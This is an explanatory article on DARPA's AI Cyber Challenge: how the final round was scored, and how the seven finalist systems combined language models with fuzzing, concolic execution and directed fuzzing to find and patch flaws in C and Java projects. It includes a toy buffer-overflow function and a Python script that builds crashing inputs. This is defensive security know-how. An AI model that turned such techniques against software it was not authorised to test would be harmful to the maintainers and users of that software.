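# DARPA AI Cyber Challenge systems: language models combined with fuzzing and program analysis

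## The competition, the seven finalist systems and the terms needed to follow them

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year competition (2023–2025) for computer systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which was interested in the software that hospitals depend on. Entrants are usually called cyber reasoning systems (CRSs). A CRS finds a vulnerability, proves that it is real and writes a patch for it. The seven systems that reached the final all combined large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with older methods of testing and analysing programs.

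DARPA announced the contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. In March 2024 it gave seven small businesses $1 million each to build a system, according to Trail of Bits (2024), one of the recipients. Forty-two teams entered. For the semifinal in August 2024, according to DARPA (2024), the organisers tested nearly 40 systems on five pieces of software in which they had planted vulnerabilities: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and the text extractor Apache Tika. Together, the systems found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one flaw in SQLite3 that the organisers had not planted. The top seven teams received $2 million each and a year to improve their systems, on condition that they then publish the code. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven systems.

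Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied the commercial models. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), each company donated $350,000 in credits for the final stage, or $50,000 per team, and Microsoft and the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation advised organisers and teams. Teams used the donated credits for development. For the scored final, each team had a separate budget of $50,000 for model calls and $85,000 for cloud computing. The final began on 26 June 2025, and the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours.

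DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, came first and won $4 million. The New York security company Trail of Bits came second and won $3 million. Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, came third and won $1.5 million. These prizes, the semifinal prizes and the small-business awards total $29.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H then added $1.4 million, or $200,000 a team, for integrating the systems into software that critical infrastructure uses.

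DARPA ran an earlier contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. It started with over 100 teams, according to DARPA's *CGC*, and ended on 4 August 2016 with a game of capture-the-flag between seven machines, none of which had a language model. Each machine defended its own copies of a set of programs and looked for weaknesses in its opponents' copies. The organisers wrote the programs for the contest and supplied them as binaries (compiled code without the source). The programs ran on an artificial platform with only seven system calls (the requests a program can make of its operating system). The winner was Mayhem, from the Carnegie Mellon spin-off ForAllSecure, which searched for flaws by symbolic execution, a method that treats a program's input as unknowns in a set of equations. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported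 that Mayhem won even though it crashed more than halfway through the contest.

AIxCC replaced the invented programs with real C and Java projects, gave the systems the source code, and dropped the attacks on rivals. Scores from 2016 and 2025 therefore can't be compared to measure progress. There is more continuity among the participants. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) lists Shellphish, a 2025 finalist, in third place in the preliminary results. Theori had members from the Mayhem team, and Lacrosse rebuilt a system that was almost ten years old.

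### The terms, on one small example

Suppose a C library reads pictures in an invented format. Each file starts with the letters PICT, then one byte for the length of the picture's title, then the title.

```c
void read_title(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char title[64];
    if (size < 5 || memcmp(data, "PICT", 4) != 0) return;
    uint8_t n = data[4];
    if (size < 5 + n) return;
    memcpy(title, data + 5, n);    /* nothing checks that n <= 64 */
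    save_title(title, n);
}
```

The function sets aside 64 bytes of memory, called a buffer, and copies in as many bytes as the file declares. One byte can hold any number up to 255. A file with a 200-byte title makes the function write 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, over whatever the program keeps there. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone who controls the input make the program misbehave. An attacker who chooses those 136 bytes carefully may be able to take over the program.

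A library runs only when another program calls it, so a tester writes a harness, a few lines of code that pass a block of bytes to `read_title`. A fuzzer then runs the harness on many inputs, often thousands a second, which it makes by flipping bits, inserting bytes or splicing older inputs together. Starting from random bytes is slow, because four of them spell PICT only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Modern fuzzers have techniques for a comparison this simple, but a checksum or a compressed block is much harder. Testers therefore supply seeds, which are inputs for the fuzzer to start from, such as a valid picture with the title "cat" in this example.

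The fuzzer also records coverage, meaning which parts of the code each input has executed. Suppose it changes only the length byte of the "cat" file, from 3 to 200. The file is now too short, so the function returns at its second check. The original "cat" file never reached that return, so the fuzzer adds the new input to its corpus, the collection of useful inputs from which it makes further ones. If a later change happens to lengthen this file to 205 bytes, the file passes the check and overruns the buffer. Keeping the first input let the fuzzer reach the overrun in two steps, though neither change alone would have caused it.

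The overrun may go unnoticed, because C programs often keep running after corrupting their own memory. A sanitizer is instrumentation that makes the program crash with a report when such an error occurs. AddressSanitizer, the usual one for memory errors in C, puts forbidden zones around each buffer and stops the program if it touches one. Java needs other checks because the language already blocks writes outside a buffer. Team Atlanta explain that most Java vulnerabilities involve a call to a security-critical function, such as one that builds a database command. Jazzer, the standard fuzzer for Java, includes detectors for misuse of such functions.

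An input that triggers the vulnerability when it goes through a harness is a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, write the task down formally. Given a set of harnesses *H* and software *S*, a system must return a harness *h* from *H*, a sanitizer *san* and an input *I* such that

Trigger(*h*, *san*, *I*, *S*) = True.

The shortest input that triggers the flaw in the picture library is 70 bytes long. It consists of PICT, a length byte of 65, and a 65-byte title whose last byte is written just past the end of the buffer. Adding one line that rejects any title over 64 bytes would patch the flaw.

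Two other methods start from the code. Static analysis examines the program without running it, so it needs neither a harness nor an input that triggers the bug. A static analyser can trace `n` from the file to the copy, find no comparison with 64 on the way and raise an alert. The drawback is that it also raises false alarms, because in a large program the length check may be in another function and the analyser may fail to connect it with the copy.

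Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on an input, such as the "cat" file, and records the conditions that any input must meet to follow the same path. Here, the first four bytes must spell PICT and the file must hold at least 5 + *n* bytes. A solver then takes these conditions, together with *n* > 64, and calculates a PoV. The method is exact but hard to scale. Team Atlanta, the only finalist to use it, found that even leading tools needed substantial engineering before they could handle software of realistic size.

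A language model can read the same function as text and describe the missing check or write a short script that builds the 70-byte file, though it may get the arithmetic wrong. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it calls tools, reads the results and decides the next step. Here it might search the source for `read_title`, write the script, run the harness on the output, get no crash because the file is three bytes too short, and correct the script. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code around the model, including the rule for when to abandon an attempt.

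The finalists had some of this ready-made, because the organisers drew their challenges from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has used since 2016 to fuzz important open-source projects continuously. By May 2025 it had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. It was valuable to the contest because it packages each project with harnesses and working build instructions for the various sanitizers (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025, *ATLANTIS*). According to Theori (2025), building an arbitrary project is difficult, and only this packaging made it possible.

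So the phrase "without human help" covers only the work done after people had made the software compile and decided which functions a harness should call. The final included five challenges without harnesses, but the organisers left them out of the scoring.

### Seven systems and how far each relied on models

The fullest study of the final is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the code of all seven systems, the organisers' database and questions put to every team. Its authors include members of Team Atlanta and two other finalist teams, along with staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition for DARPA. The design ideas and spending figures below come from this study, and the systems appear in order of their final ranking.

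| System | Team and background | Design idea | Spent on models, out of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta: Georgia Tech, Samsung Research, KAIST, POSTECH | Run many independent methods side by side and keep any that contributes something of its own. | $29,400 of $103,300 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits: security company, New York | Break the work into fixed, well-defined steps and use mid-tier models only where older tools fall short. | $21,100 of $39,600 |
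| RoboDuck | Theori: security company, United States and South Korea | Give agents as much of the work as possible, organised around a list of suspected bugs. | $11,500 of $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain: academic team led from Texas A&M | Keep the architecture simple and run 23 different model-based strategies, each a separate script. | $12,200 of $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish: UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State, Purdue | Cover as many techniques as possible, with 53 components on a custom platform. | $2,900 of $57,800 |
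| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug: six universities led by Northwestern | Find bugs with simple, stable fuzzing and program analysis, and keep models to side jobs such as making seeds. | $1,100 of $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse: the company SIFT, Minneapolis | Coordinate fuzzers and several language models through a central task distributor written in Lisp. | $600 of $7,800 |

The teams disagreed about whether language models should replace the older tools or assist them. Theori chose a design it calls "LLM-first", with fuzzing and static analysis as backups, partly because such a system improves without extra work whenever the models do. Taesoo Kim, the Georgia Tech professor who led Team Atlanta, argued in The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) that models can use the traditional tools and that giving those tools up "is not the way to go".

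Before the results were out, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) sorted the field into three camps on the strength of podcast interviews. Theori and FuzzingBrain were AI-first, Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug hybrid, and Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Lacrosse had added models to traditional security tools. This was a rival's best guess, made before the code was public, and it holds up only in part. Zhang and colleagues found that BugBuster's bug-finding centres on conventional fuzzing and analysis, and models took only about 3% of its spending. Trail of Bits put their own system in the traditional camp, yet it spent 53% of its money on models, the largest share of any finalist; RoboDuck, the most agentic design, spent 36%. A system can call a model constantly and still confine it to narrow jobs. (The model spending of Shellphish and Lacrosse needs some care, too: Shellphish set their model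 budget incorrectly, and Lacrosse's system stopped working early in the final.)

Zhang and colleagues found agents for writing PoVs directly in the code of five of the seven systems, which contradicts Theori's statement that no other team had chosen this approach. The same five systems also passed the agents' output to their fuzzers.

This exchange between model and fuzzer is the reason to study these systems as wholes. The common way to measure a language model's security ability is a bare-model test, which evaluates the model alone or with a minimal tool loop, without specialised fuzzing or analysis systems. In the picture example, a model that spots the missing check but builds a file three bytes too short fails such a test if it gets one attempt. But the same file is an excellent seed for a fuzzer, because it is only a few random changes away from causing a crash. Theori saw this in some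 cases, when its fuzzer took inputs from an agent's unfinished attempts and crashed the target before the agent did.

It is harder than the example suggests to establish how much of this a bare-model test misses. Nobody entered a model on its own in the final, and the organisers ran no baseline system alongside the seven finalists. A finalist's result also reflects both the model's ability and the quality of its tools, the engineering that kept it running and the team's tactics. The rest of this account examines what such combined systems can do that a bare-model test would not reveal, and how much of the difference can be attributed to the combination on the available evidence.

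## How the final round set its tasks and awarded points

The organisers modelled the final on the routine work of open-source maintainers, who publish releases, accept changes from contributors and receive alerts from security tools. As Zhang and colleagues describe, each of these events started a task. A new release started a full scan of the whole repository. A contributor's change started a delta scan for vulnerabilities the change had introduced. An alert arrived as a report in SARIF, the standard file format for static analysers, and the system had to judge whether the flaw it described was real. A system could also link its PoV, patch and SARIF judgement for the same flaw into a bundle, so that a maintainer would get one report instead of three.

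Every task came with source code, a deadline and tools for building and running the harnesses. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets some input crash the program through one of those harnesses. In a delta scan, the crash had to be impossible before the change, but the faulty code could be older. Suppose the program that calls the picture library refuses all files over 60 bytes, so no title is long enough to overrun the buffer. A change that removes this limit makes the overrun possible, even though the missing length check is in `read_title`, which the change doesn't touch. A system that read only the changed lines would miss the flaw.

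### The challenge set

The scored part of the final had 48 challenges, of which 16 were full scans and 32 were delta scans. They came from 24 repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in the challenges, 33 in full scans and 30 in delta scans. These belonged to 34 categories of weakness, including memory corruption, command injection and path traversal (tricking a program into using files outside the intended folder). The organisers also sent out 13 SARIF reports, 8 valid and 5 invalid.

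Some of DARPA's own figures differ. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the award slides of programme manager Andrew Carney, lists 53 challenges from 28 repositories because it includes the five unscored challenges without harnesses. It also puts the number of planted vulnerabilities at 70, which DARPA later corrected to 63.

The smallest project, the photo-metadata library libexif, has 16,000 lines of code, and the network analyser Wireshark has 4.9 million. Several projects had a single harness, while the traffic-inspection library nDPI had 55.

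Some challenges contained no planted flaws, so systems could find only flaws the organisers had not added. Zhang and colleagues count eight of these challenges, but this seems to cover only delta scans. They also list seven full scans with nothing planted, which would make 15 in all. Delta scans with planted flaws changed 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without changed from 3,200 to more than a million. A system could therefore have told from the size of a change alone whether to expect a planted flaw.

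For the final, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, with historical ones as inspiration, because a language model may already have read about published flaws. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* raised this problem in January 2024, after DARPA released a sample challenge that put a flaw disclosed in 2021 back into the Linux kernel. The company expected systems built on commercial models to score well on such flaws from memory and then do poorly outside the competition. A few of the final's flaws were real ones that the organisers found while preparing the challenges or took from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings.

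The code around the flaws was still public, so a system could in principle have found what the organisers had added by comparing a challenge with the original project. DARPA warned that doing this, or searching for signs of who had written the code, would probably lead to disqualification. It also kept the choice of projects secret until the final began.

Flaws invented for a competition may be easier to find than real ones. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, examined the flaws the organisers had added to his code. One addition copied a web header into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, which is essentially the flaw in the picture library. Three others were handlers for made-up protocols that crashed by using a null pointer. Stenberg found the flaws rather straightforward and suspected that many current tools would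 catch them, though he had only the partial details on the competition's website and had hardly looked at the other projects.

Curl had six planted flaws, two of which no finalist found, according to Zhang and colleagues. An input could reach one of these two only after a series of bit operations, and the other only through encryption and a text encoding. A flaw can be obvious in the code but hard to trigger, and the final gave no points for finding a flaw without triggering it.

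### How a challenge was scored

A team's total was the sum of its scores on the individual challenges. For each challenge, the organisers added up the points for PoVs, patches, SARIF judgements and bundles, then multiplied the sum by a factor for accuracy. Points for the first three fell steadily from full value at the start to half at the deadline, according to a time multiplier:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time).

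| Submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | 1 | The organisers can reproduce the crash. |
| Patch | 6 | 3 | It stops every known PoV for at least one flaw and passes the functional tests. |
| SARIF judgement | 1 | 0.5 | The verdict is right. |
| Bundle | up to 7 | up to 5 | All its links are right. |

SARIF judgements were timed from the report's arrival, while bundles were not timed separately. A bundle earned half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus a bonus for linking them to the right SARIF report (1 point for a PoV alone, 2 for a patch alone and 3 for both). A wrong link made the bundle's value negative. Under DARPA's published formula, the lowest possible score is −4, because the bonus drops to zero when a link is wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead give the range as −7 to +7.

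For a flaw with no SARIF report, a complete answer submitted immediately earned 12 points: 2 for the PoV, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle. A system that only found flaws could earn at most a sixth of those points. A flaw's severity did not affect its score. A null-pointer crash, which often only stops the program, earned as much as an overflow that might let an attacker take over the program.

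The accuracy multiplier was

AM = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of a system's counted submissions on that challenge that were correct. A system lost 0.01% of its points at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, 13% at 40% and 66% at 10%. Wrong submissions included PoVs that did not reproduce, patches that did not build or fixed no known flaw, superfluous patches, and mistaken SARIF judgements or bundles. Two kinds of failure were free. Extra PoVs for the same flaw did not count, and neither did patches that built but failed the functional tests, because developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test.

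Suppose a system has ten hours for a challenge. After one hour it submits a PoV, worth 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 points. After five hours it submits a correct patch, worth 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. It also submits two patches that build and pass the tests but leave the flaw in place. Two of its four submissions are correct, so *r* is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9375 and the score is

0.9375 × (1.9 + 4.5) = 6.0.

Without the two wrong patches, the score would have been 6.4. If the system also bundles its PoV with the correct patch, it gains 3.2 points before the multiplier and has three correct submissions out of five, raising the score to 9.35. If it bundles the PoV with a wrong patch instead, it loses 0.95 points, its accuracy falls to two in five, and the score drops to 4.74.

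The multiplier penalised a few wrong guesses lightly and large numbers of them heavily. In the version without a bundle, the first wrong patch lowers the score by 0.08 points, the second by 0.32, and a third would lower it by a further 0.43. A correct patch for a second flaw, submitted at the halfway point, would add 4.5 points. A system with no errors so far therefore gains on average from submitting a speculative patch, even one with only a 2% chance of being right.

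The multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so the points a team lost also depended on which challenges its errors were in. FuzzingBrain got 54% of its submissions right and RoboDuck 44%, according to Carney. FuzzingBrain still lost a larger share of its points, 8.1% compared with RoboDuck's 7.2%.

### What changed after the semifinal

In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw that its own system had already triggered. This held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. For the final, the organisers dropped this requirement and changed how they tested patches. They pooled the PoVs from all seven systems, added their own, and after the deadline ran each patch against every PoV for the flaw it was meant to fix.

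Pooling the teams' PoVs made superficial patches riskier. A patch to the picture library that rejects titles of exactly 200 bytes would stop a 200-byte PoV, but another team's 65-byte PoV would still crash the program. Trail of Bits welcomed the change in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) because it gave teams a reason to repair the cause of a flaw instead of filtering out one input. Pooling also meant that a team could hurt its rivals by submitting a new PoV that invalidated their patches.

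The other large change was the move to OSS-Fuzz. For the semifinal, the organisers had to do substantial engineering work to turn each of the five repositories into challenges. The ready-made packaging of OSS-Fuzz made 24 scored repositories manageable in the final. The organisers started from a list of projects important to infrastructure and health care, and worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add some that the service did not yet cover. The final also introduced delta scans, SARIF reports, bundles and the speed bonus.

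DARPA reported that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal, and called this a sign of significant technical progress. The new conditions may explain some of the rise. Almost half of the final's planted flaws were in delta scans, where the system was given the change to examine. The teams also ran their systems on their own cloud clusters, whereas the semifinal had confined them to a tightly restricted sandbox. Before the final, they had three unscored rehearsals in which the systems ran unattended and both the organizers and the teams found faults to fix.

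Each team had $50,000 to spend on models, an average of about $940 for each of the 53 challenges, and $85,000 for cloud computing. Teams could not use money left over in one budget to cover a shortage in the other, and if a team overspent either one, nothing it submitted afterwards counted. No team reached either limit. The systems could use the internet only to contact the competition's server, the approved model services and the sources they needed to build and run the harnesses.

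### Abilities the rules did not test

Teams earned no points for writing harnesses. DARPA treated the five challenges that came without harnesses as optional research, gave them no separate budget, and never ran them alongside scored ones. The scored challenges came with 301 human-written harnesses, and a flaw in code that no harness reached earned no points. The AI Cyber Challenge archive includes SHERPA, a separate tool that writes harnesses for code that attackers can reach.

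A PoV only had to cause a crash. It did not have to be a working exploit, meaning an input that gives an attacker something useful, such as control of the program or access to its data. In the picture library, writing a single byte past the end of the buffer is enough for full points, but an attacker would still have to work out what to write there and how to get past the computer's defences. The final's results are therefore evidence of how well the systems could find and repair flaws, but provide little evidence of how well they could attack.

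The reliance on crashes also excluded some kinds of flaw. A program that shows one patient's records to another may run normally while doing so, and no harness would report a fault unless someone had written a check for that case. Only flaws in C and Java counted in the final, although DARPA's early proposal, which Trail of Bits reviewed in 2024, included Rust, Go, JavaScript and Python, among other languages.

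It is less clear whether the scoring required patches to be fully semantically correct. A semantically incorrect patch can pass the automatic checks but leave the flaw in place or damage the program's behaviour. The pooled PoVs caught some of these patches, but a flaw can have triggers that nobody found, and a project's tests cover only part of what it does. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) state in *PATCHISLAND*, a paper on Team Atlanta's patching system, that the organisers also checked patches by hand after the round, so a patch had to be semantically correct to count.

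DARPA promised a further review of patches. It banned some kinds, such as fixing a double free (releasing the same piece of memory twice) by deleting every call that releases memory, but it published no standard for judging the rest. Zhang and colleagues list semantic correctness among the areas the contest did not cover. Patches also lost no points for slowing the program down. Trail of Bits had asked for such a penalty in 2024, but in the final, DARPA considered performance only as a basis for honorary awards.

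## Fuzzing assisted by language models

All seven finalists ran ordinary fuzzers on the harnesses that came with each challenge, starting with the OSS-Fuzz defaults, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java. Every team except FuzzingBrain also used language models to give the fuzzers better inputs. FuzzingBrain instead used its models to write PoVs directly. Zhang and colleagues found that BugBuster and Lacrosse relied on fuzzing for all their PoVs.

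### Parallel fuzzers and the shared corpus

One copy of a fuzzer typically occupies one processor core, so the teams ran many copies at once. Copies that work separately waste effort, because each has to find its own way to code that others have already reached. Every team except FuzzingBrain therefore synchronised the corpora, so that when an input reached new code in one copy, the others received it too. In the picture example, one copy might find the file with the length byte of 200, and any other copy could then make the second change that overruns the buffer.

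Atlantis, Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse also ran AFL++, a popular open-source fuzzer for C that chooses and mutates inputs differently from libFuzzer. Atlantis went furthest in combining fuzzers. Its C subsystem first tried a custom fuzzer, which was fast but fragile. If the custom fuzzer aborted more than ten times in a 20-minute slot, the system switched that harness to AFL++. If AFL++ also failed, it used libFuzzer, the slowest of the three but the one the challenges were designed for. A second subsystem, Atlantis-Multilang, fuzzed the same C harnesses with as few changes to the build as possible. Team Atlanta made the two subsystems different so that one fault would not stop both.

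A separate component merged the results. It ran each new input, kept it if it reached code that no earlier input had reached, and sent it to the other fuzzers. It limited the first run of each input to one second. Slower inputs went into a queue for a longer test, because a hang could also earn points. By default, an input that kept the program busy for 25 seconds counted as a PoV.

Delta scans also required choosing which harnesses to fuzz. A project can have dozens, and many of them never run the changed code. Static analysis can identify these, but Kim and colleagues found that it took several hours on SQLite3 and wrongly ruled out some harnesses in curl. A delta scan in the final lasted six hours. Atlantis therefore began with a faster test. It compiled each harness with and without the change, using settings that strip out unused code. If the two programs were identical, the change could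 not affect that harness, so Atlantis stopped fuzzing it.

### Seeds collected before the competition

Five teams brought their own seeds, gathered from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub. They did not know which projects the final would use, so most of their systems had to match seeds to harnesses during the run. Team Atlanta collected files from over 400 projects and sorted them into 90 categories, such as SQL queries and HTML documents. For each challenge, a language model read the harness and selected the matching categories. RoboDuck ranked seeds by the coverage they achieved, while Artiphishell and BugBuster compared harness names and the input formats that a language model inferred. Lacrosse instead used its seeds every time.

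Collections like these help with common formats. No public collection contains files for the invented picture library, so a system would have to make its own.

### Seeds written by a language model

Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse used a language model to generate seeds at the start of a challenge. The model reads the harness, follows the calls into the project's code and works out the input format the program expects. It then usually writes a Python script that produces inputs, rather than writing them directly. The system runs the script and adds the results to the corpus. A script can calculate lengths and offsets that a model might get wrong, and a single script can produce thousands of different files.

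Scripts are most useful when a program checks its input with arithmetic. Suppose a later version of the picture format compresses the title. A file now starts with the letters PICZ, followed by a four-byte CRC-32 checksum and a block of data compressed with the zlib library. The program calculates the block's checksum and decompresses the block only if the result matches the stored value. The decompressed data contains the length byte and the title, and the program still copies the title without checking that it fits into 64 bytes.

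A fuzzer starts from a valid file with the title "cat". If it changes the block, the stored checksum is almost certainly wrong, and a random four-byte value is right only once in 2³² attempts, or about 4.3 billion. The compressed block also ends with zlib's own checksum of the uncompressed data, which adds another factor of 2³². Blind mutation therefore needs about

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts

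to get a different title past both checks. At 5,000 attempts a second, this would take about 117 million years on one core, or 117,000 years on a thousand cores. Even this is generous, because most random changes also damage the compressed data. The fuzzer can't solve the problem in two steps, as it did with the original format, because correcting the inner checksum changes the block and makes the outer checksum wrong again.

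A model that has read the code can write this script:

```python
import random, struct, zlib

def generate(rnd: random.Random) -> bytes:
    n = rnd.choice([0, 3, 63, 64, 65, 200, 255])
    title = bytes(rnd.randrange(256) for _ in range(n))
    block = zlib.compress(bytes([n]) + title)
    return b"PICZ" + struct.pack(">I", zlib.crc32(block)) + block
```

The script picks a length, fills the title with random bytes, compresses the result and calculates the checksum last. Every file it produces passes both checks. Three of the seven lengths are over 64, so the script triggers the overrun after two or three attempts on average.

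Many real fuzzers record the values that a program compares and copy the expected value into the input. This could defeat the outer checksum, because that checksum is stored in the file as plain bytes. Kim and colleagues explain that Jazzer's version of this technique works when the compared value comes almost directly from the input. It works less well after checksums and multi-step encodings, or when several distant conditions must hold at once.

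The final contained similar obstacles. Input had to pass through zlib decompression to reach one planted flaw in the PDF library PDFBox, and through URL decoding to reach one in Apache Commons Compress. Finalists triggered both flaws, but plain fuzzing in a later experiment did not. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models, but do not separate the contribution of seed scripts from that of agents that write PoVs directly.

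Atlantis used a tool called DeepGenerator to generate inputs throughout its C challenges. One agent wrote scripts from the harness, another wrote scripts aimed at the code change in a delta scan, and a third rewrote scripts that reached little code or often failed. For Java, the team had time to use the tool only for starting seeds. In internal tests, Kim and colleagues compared ten-minute fuzzing sessions with and without these seeds. Coverage rose by more than 40% in over a fifth of the projects, and the largest increase was 2,952%. Such a short test favours good seeds because a fuzzer without them has little time to catch up, whereas challenges in the final lasted six or twelve hours.

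### Getting past the point where coverage stalls

Once the fuzzers have run for a while, the coverage record shows where they are stuck. With the compressed picture format, they might reach the checksum comparison millions of times without running the line after it. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell showed such places to a model and asked it for an input that would get further.

Buttercup and RoboDuck focused on "frontier" functions, which are at the edge of the code the fuzzers had covered. Theori, RoboDuck's developer, called its tool for this Branch Flipper because the task is to reverse the outcome of a condition. Artiphishell let the language model choose which obstacles to work on.

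If a fuzzer added nothing to its corpus for two minutes, Atlantis ran a recent seed and recorded the chain of function calls, the lines executed, and the values of variables on entering and leaving the deepest function. The model received this record along with the coverage so far and suggested changes to the seed. For the picture format, the record could show the calculated checksum next to the stored one, which makes the problem much easier to see than from the source code alone. Kim and colleagues report that these suggestions reached new branches, but they don't say how often.

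### Grammars, dictionaries and extra feedback

A script can produce valid files, but a fuzzer that then flips bytes at random will soon make them invalid. A grammar describes the format's structure, so a fuzzer can use it to change one part of a file and keep the rest consistent.

In Atlantis, a model wrote grammars in Testlang, a language the team had designed. A Testlang description of the original picture format would contain a one-byte length field and a string field whose size depends on it. A mutator could then replace "cat" with a longer title and correct the length byte, or give a wrong length to test how the program handles errors. The model could attach a Python function for compressed data and other parts that are hard to describe. The model also listed the lines of source code that the resulting inputs should reach. The system compared this list with the actual coverage and returned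 the differences to the model for the next revision.

Team Atlanta treated these grammars as hints. A wrong grammar wasted computing time but could not produce a false PoV, because an input still had to crash the program. Artiphishell's models wrote grammars for Nautilus, an existing grammar-based fuzzer, while RoboDuck's models expressed the format as a Python decoder.

A dictionary is simpler. It lists strings, such as PICT, that the fuzzer inserts whole. A dictionary also helps with URL encoding. An encoded slash, %2F, is three bytes long, so random mutation produces it at a given position about once in 16.8 million attempts, whereas a fuzzer with a dictionary can insert it in one step. A dictionary doesn't help with a checksum, because the correct value is different for every file.

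Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse extracted their dictionaries from the software without a language model. Atlantis prompted a model for strings that suited each function, and used them only on inputs that had already reached that function. It prompted the model several times for the values that a function compared its input with, and kept only the strings that appeared in every answer, to remove any that the model had made up. This method produced six candidate PoVs in the final, none of which passed verification.

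Artiphishell was the only system in which a model changed what the fuzzer counted as progress. In the original picture library, valid files with titles of 10 and 60 bytes run the same code, so a fuzzer that already has the first will usually discard the second, even though the second is much closer to overrunning the buffer. Annotations in the style of IJON, a research tool from 2020, can make the fuzzer keep the input with the largest value of `n` so far. Artiphishell's models added such annotations to the code under test.

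Atlantis and Artiphishell also altered the Java sanitizers. Jazzer reports a command injection when the program tries to run a command called "jazze". An input that makes the program run "jazzy" reveals the same flaw, but the sanitizer doesn't report it. Artiphishell loosened some sanitizers and Atlantis modified others to give the fuzzers more guidance towards inputs that would satisfy the official checks.

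### Concolic execution

For concolic execution in C, Atlantis used SymCC, an open-source tool that adds the necessary tracking to a program during compilation. Kim and colleagues tried SymCC on 411 C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz and could compile only 250 at first, but 409 after repairs.

SymCC also stops tracking input data that passes through library functions it has no description of. For example, after a call to `recv`, which reads from a network connection, it treats the received bytes as fixed numbers rather than as part of the input. Before the competition, the team had a language model write Python descriptions of such functions, and thirteen went into the final system. The model's versions were often wrong and people had to correct them, so the team did not let the system write new ones during the final.

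For Java, the team wrote a new engine on top of an existing interpreter. The engine stores a formula next to each value that depends on the input. In a test on the image library Apache Commons Imaging, it started from the corpus produced by an hour of fuzzing and raised branch coverage by about 9.5%. For example, it got past a check that a table number in a JPEG file was within range, which the fuzzer's inputs had kept failing.

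The same engine could also look for the most damaging input on a path. When a program set aside memory for an array, the solver searched for values that passed every earlier check and made the array as large as possible. This triggered an out-of-memory error in a Commons Compress challenge from one of the rehearsals. The main difficulty is the number of conditions, since a loop can add thousands. The engine therefore recorded only about five from any one place in the code, at the risk of losing some that mattered.

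### Directed fuzzing

Whereas an ordinary fuzzer treats all new code equally, a directed fuzzer prioritises inputs that come closer to chosen lines, which should make it well suited to delta scans. Atlantis and BugBuster were the only finalists to use directed fuzzing in its classic form.

For C, Team Atlanta built a directed fuzzer called Bullseye on top of AFL++. Before fuzzing starts, it calculates how close each part of the program is to the target. It then spends more effort on inputs that get near the target or pass many landmarks elsewhere in the program, so that the search doesn't settle on one route too early. In delta scans, a language model chose a target line from each changed passage.

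Kim and colleagues tested Bullseye against AFL++ on 11 targets that the organisers had supplied before the final, with five nine-hour runs of each fuzzer per target. Bullseye triggered the flaw sooner on seven targets and AFL++ on four. On nine of the 11, both fuzzers needed less than 15 minutes on average, so the difference would hardly matter in a challenge lasting several hours. Bullseye had a clearer advantage on the other two. It found a flaw in the image library LibTIFF in four of its five runs, after more than three hours on average, while AFL++ never found it. On a libexif target, each fuzzer succeeded in three runs, but Bullseye took 67 minutes on average and AFL++ took 180.

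For Java, Atlantis used a modified version of the Jazzer fuzzer to target calls to security-critical functions. A large project can contain thousands of these calls, so static analysis first filtered out those whose arguments an attacker could not influence. This left fewer than 100 calls in 95% of the team's benchmark cases. The fuzzer worked on up to 15 at a time and spent twice as long on those related to a code change or a SARIF report.

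BugBuster used program slicing to find the code that can affect a chosen line, then recorded coverage only along the relevant paths. Its fuzzers therefore ignored newly reached code elsewhere in the program.

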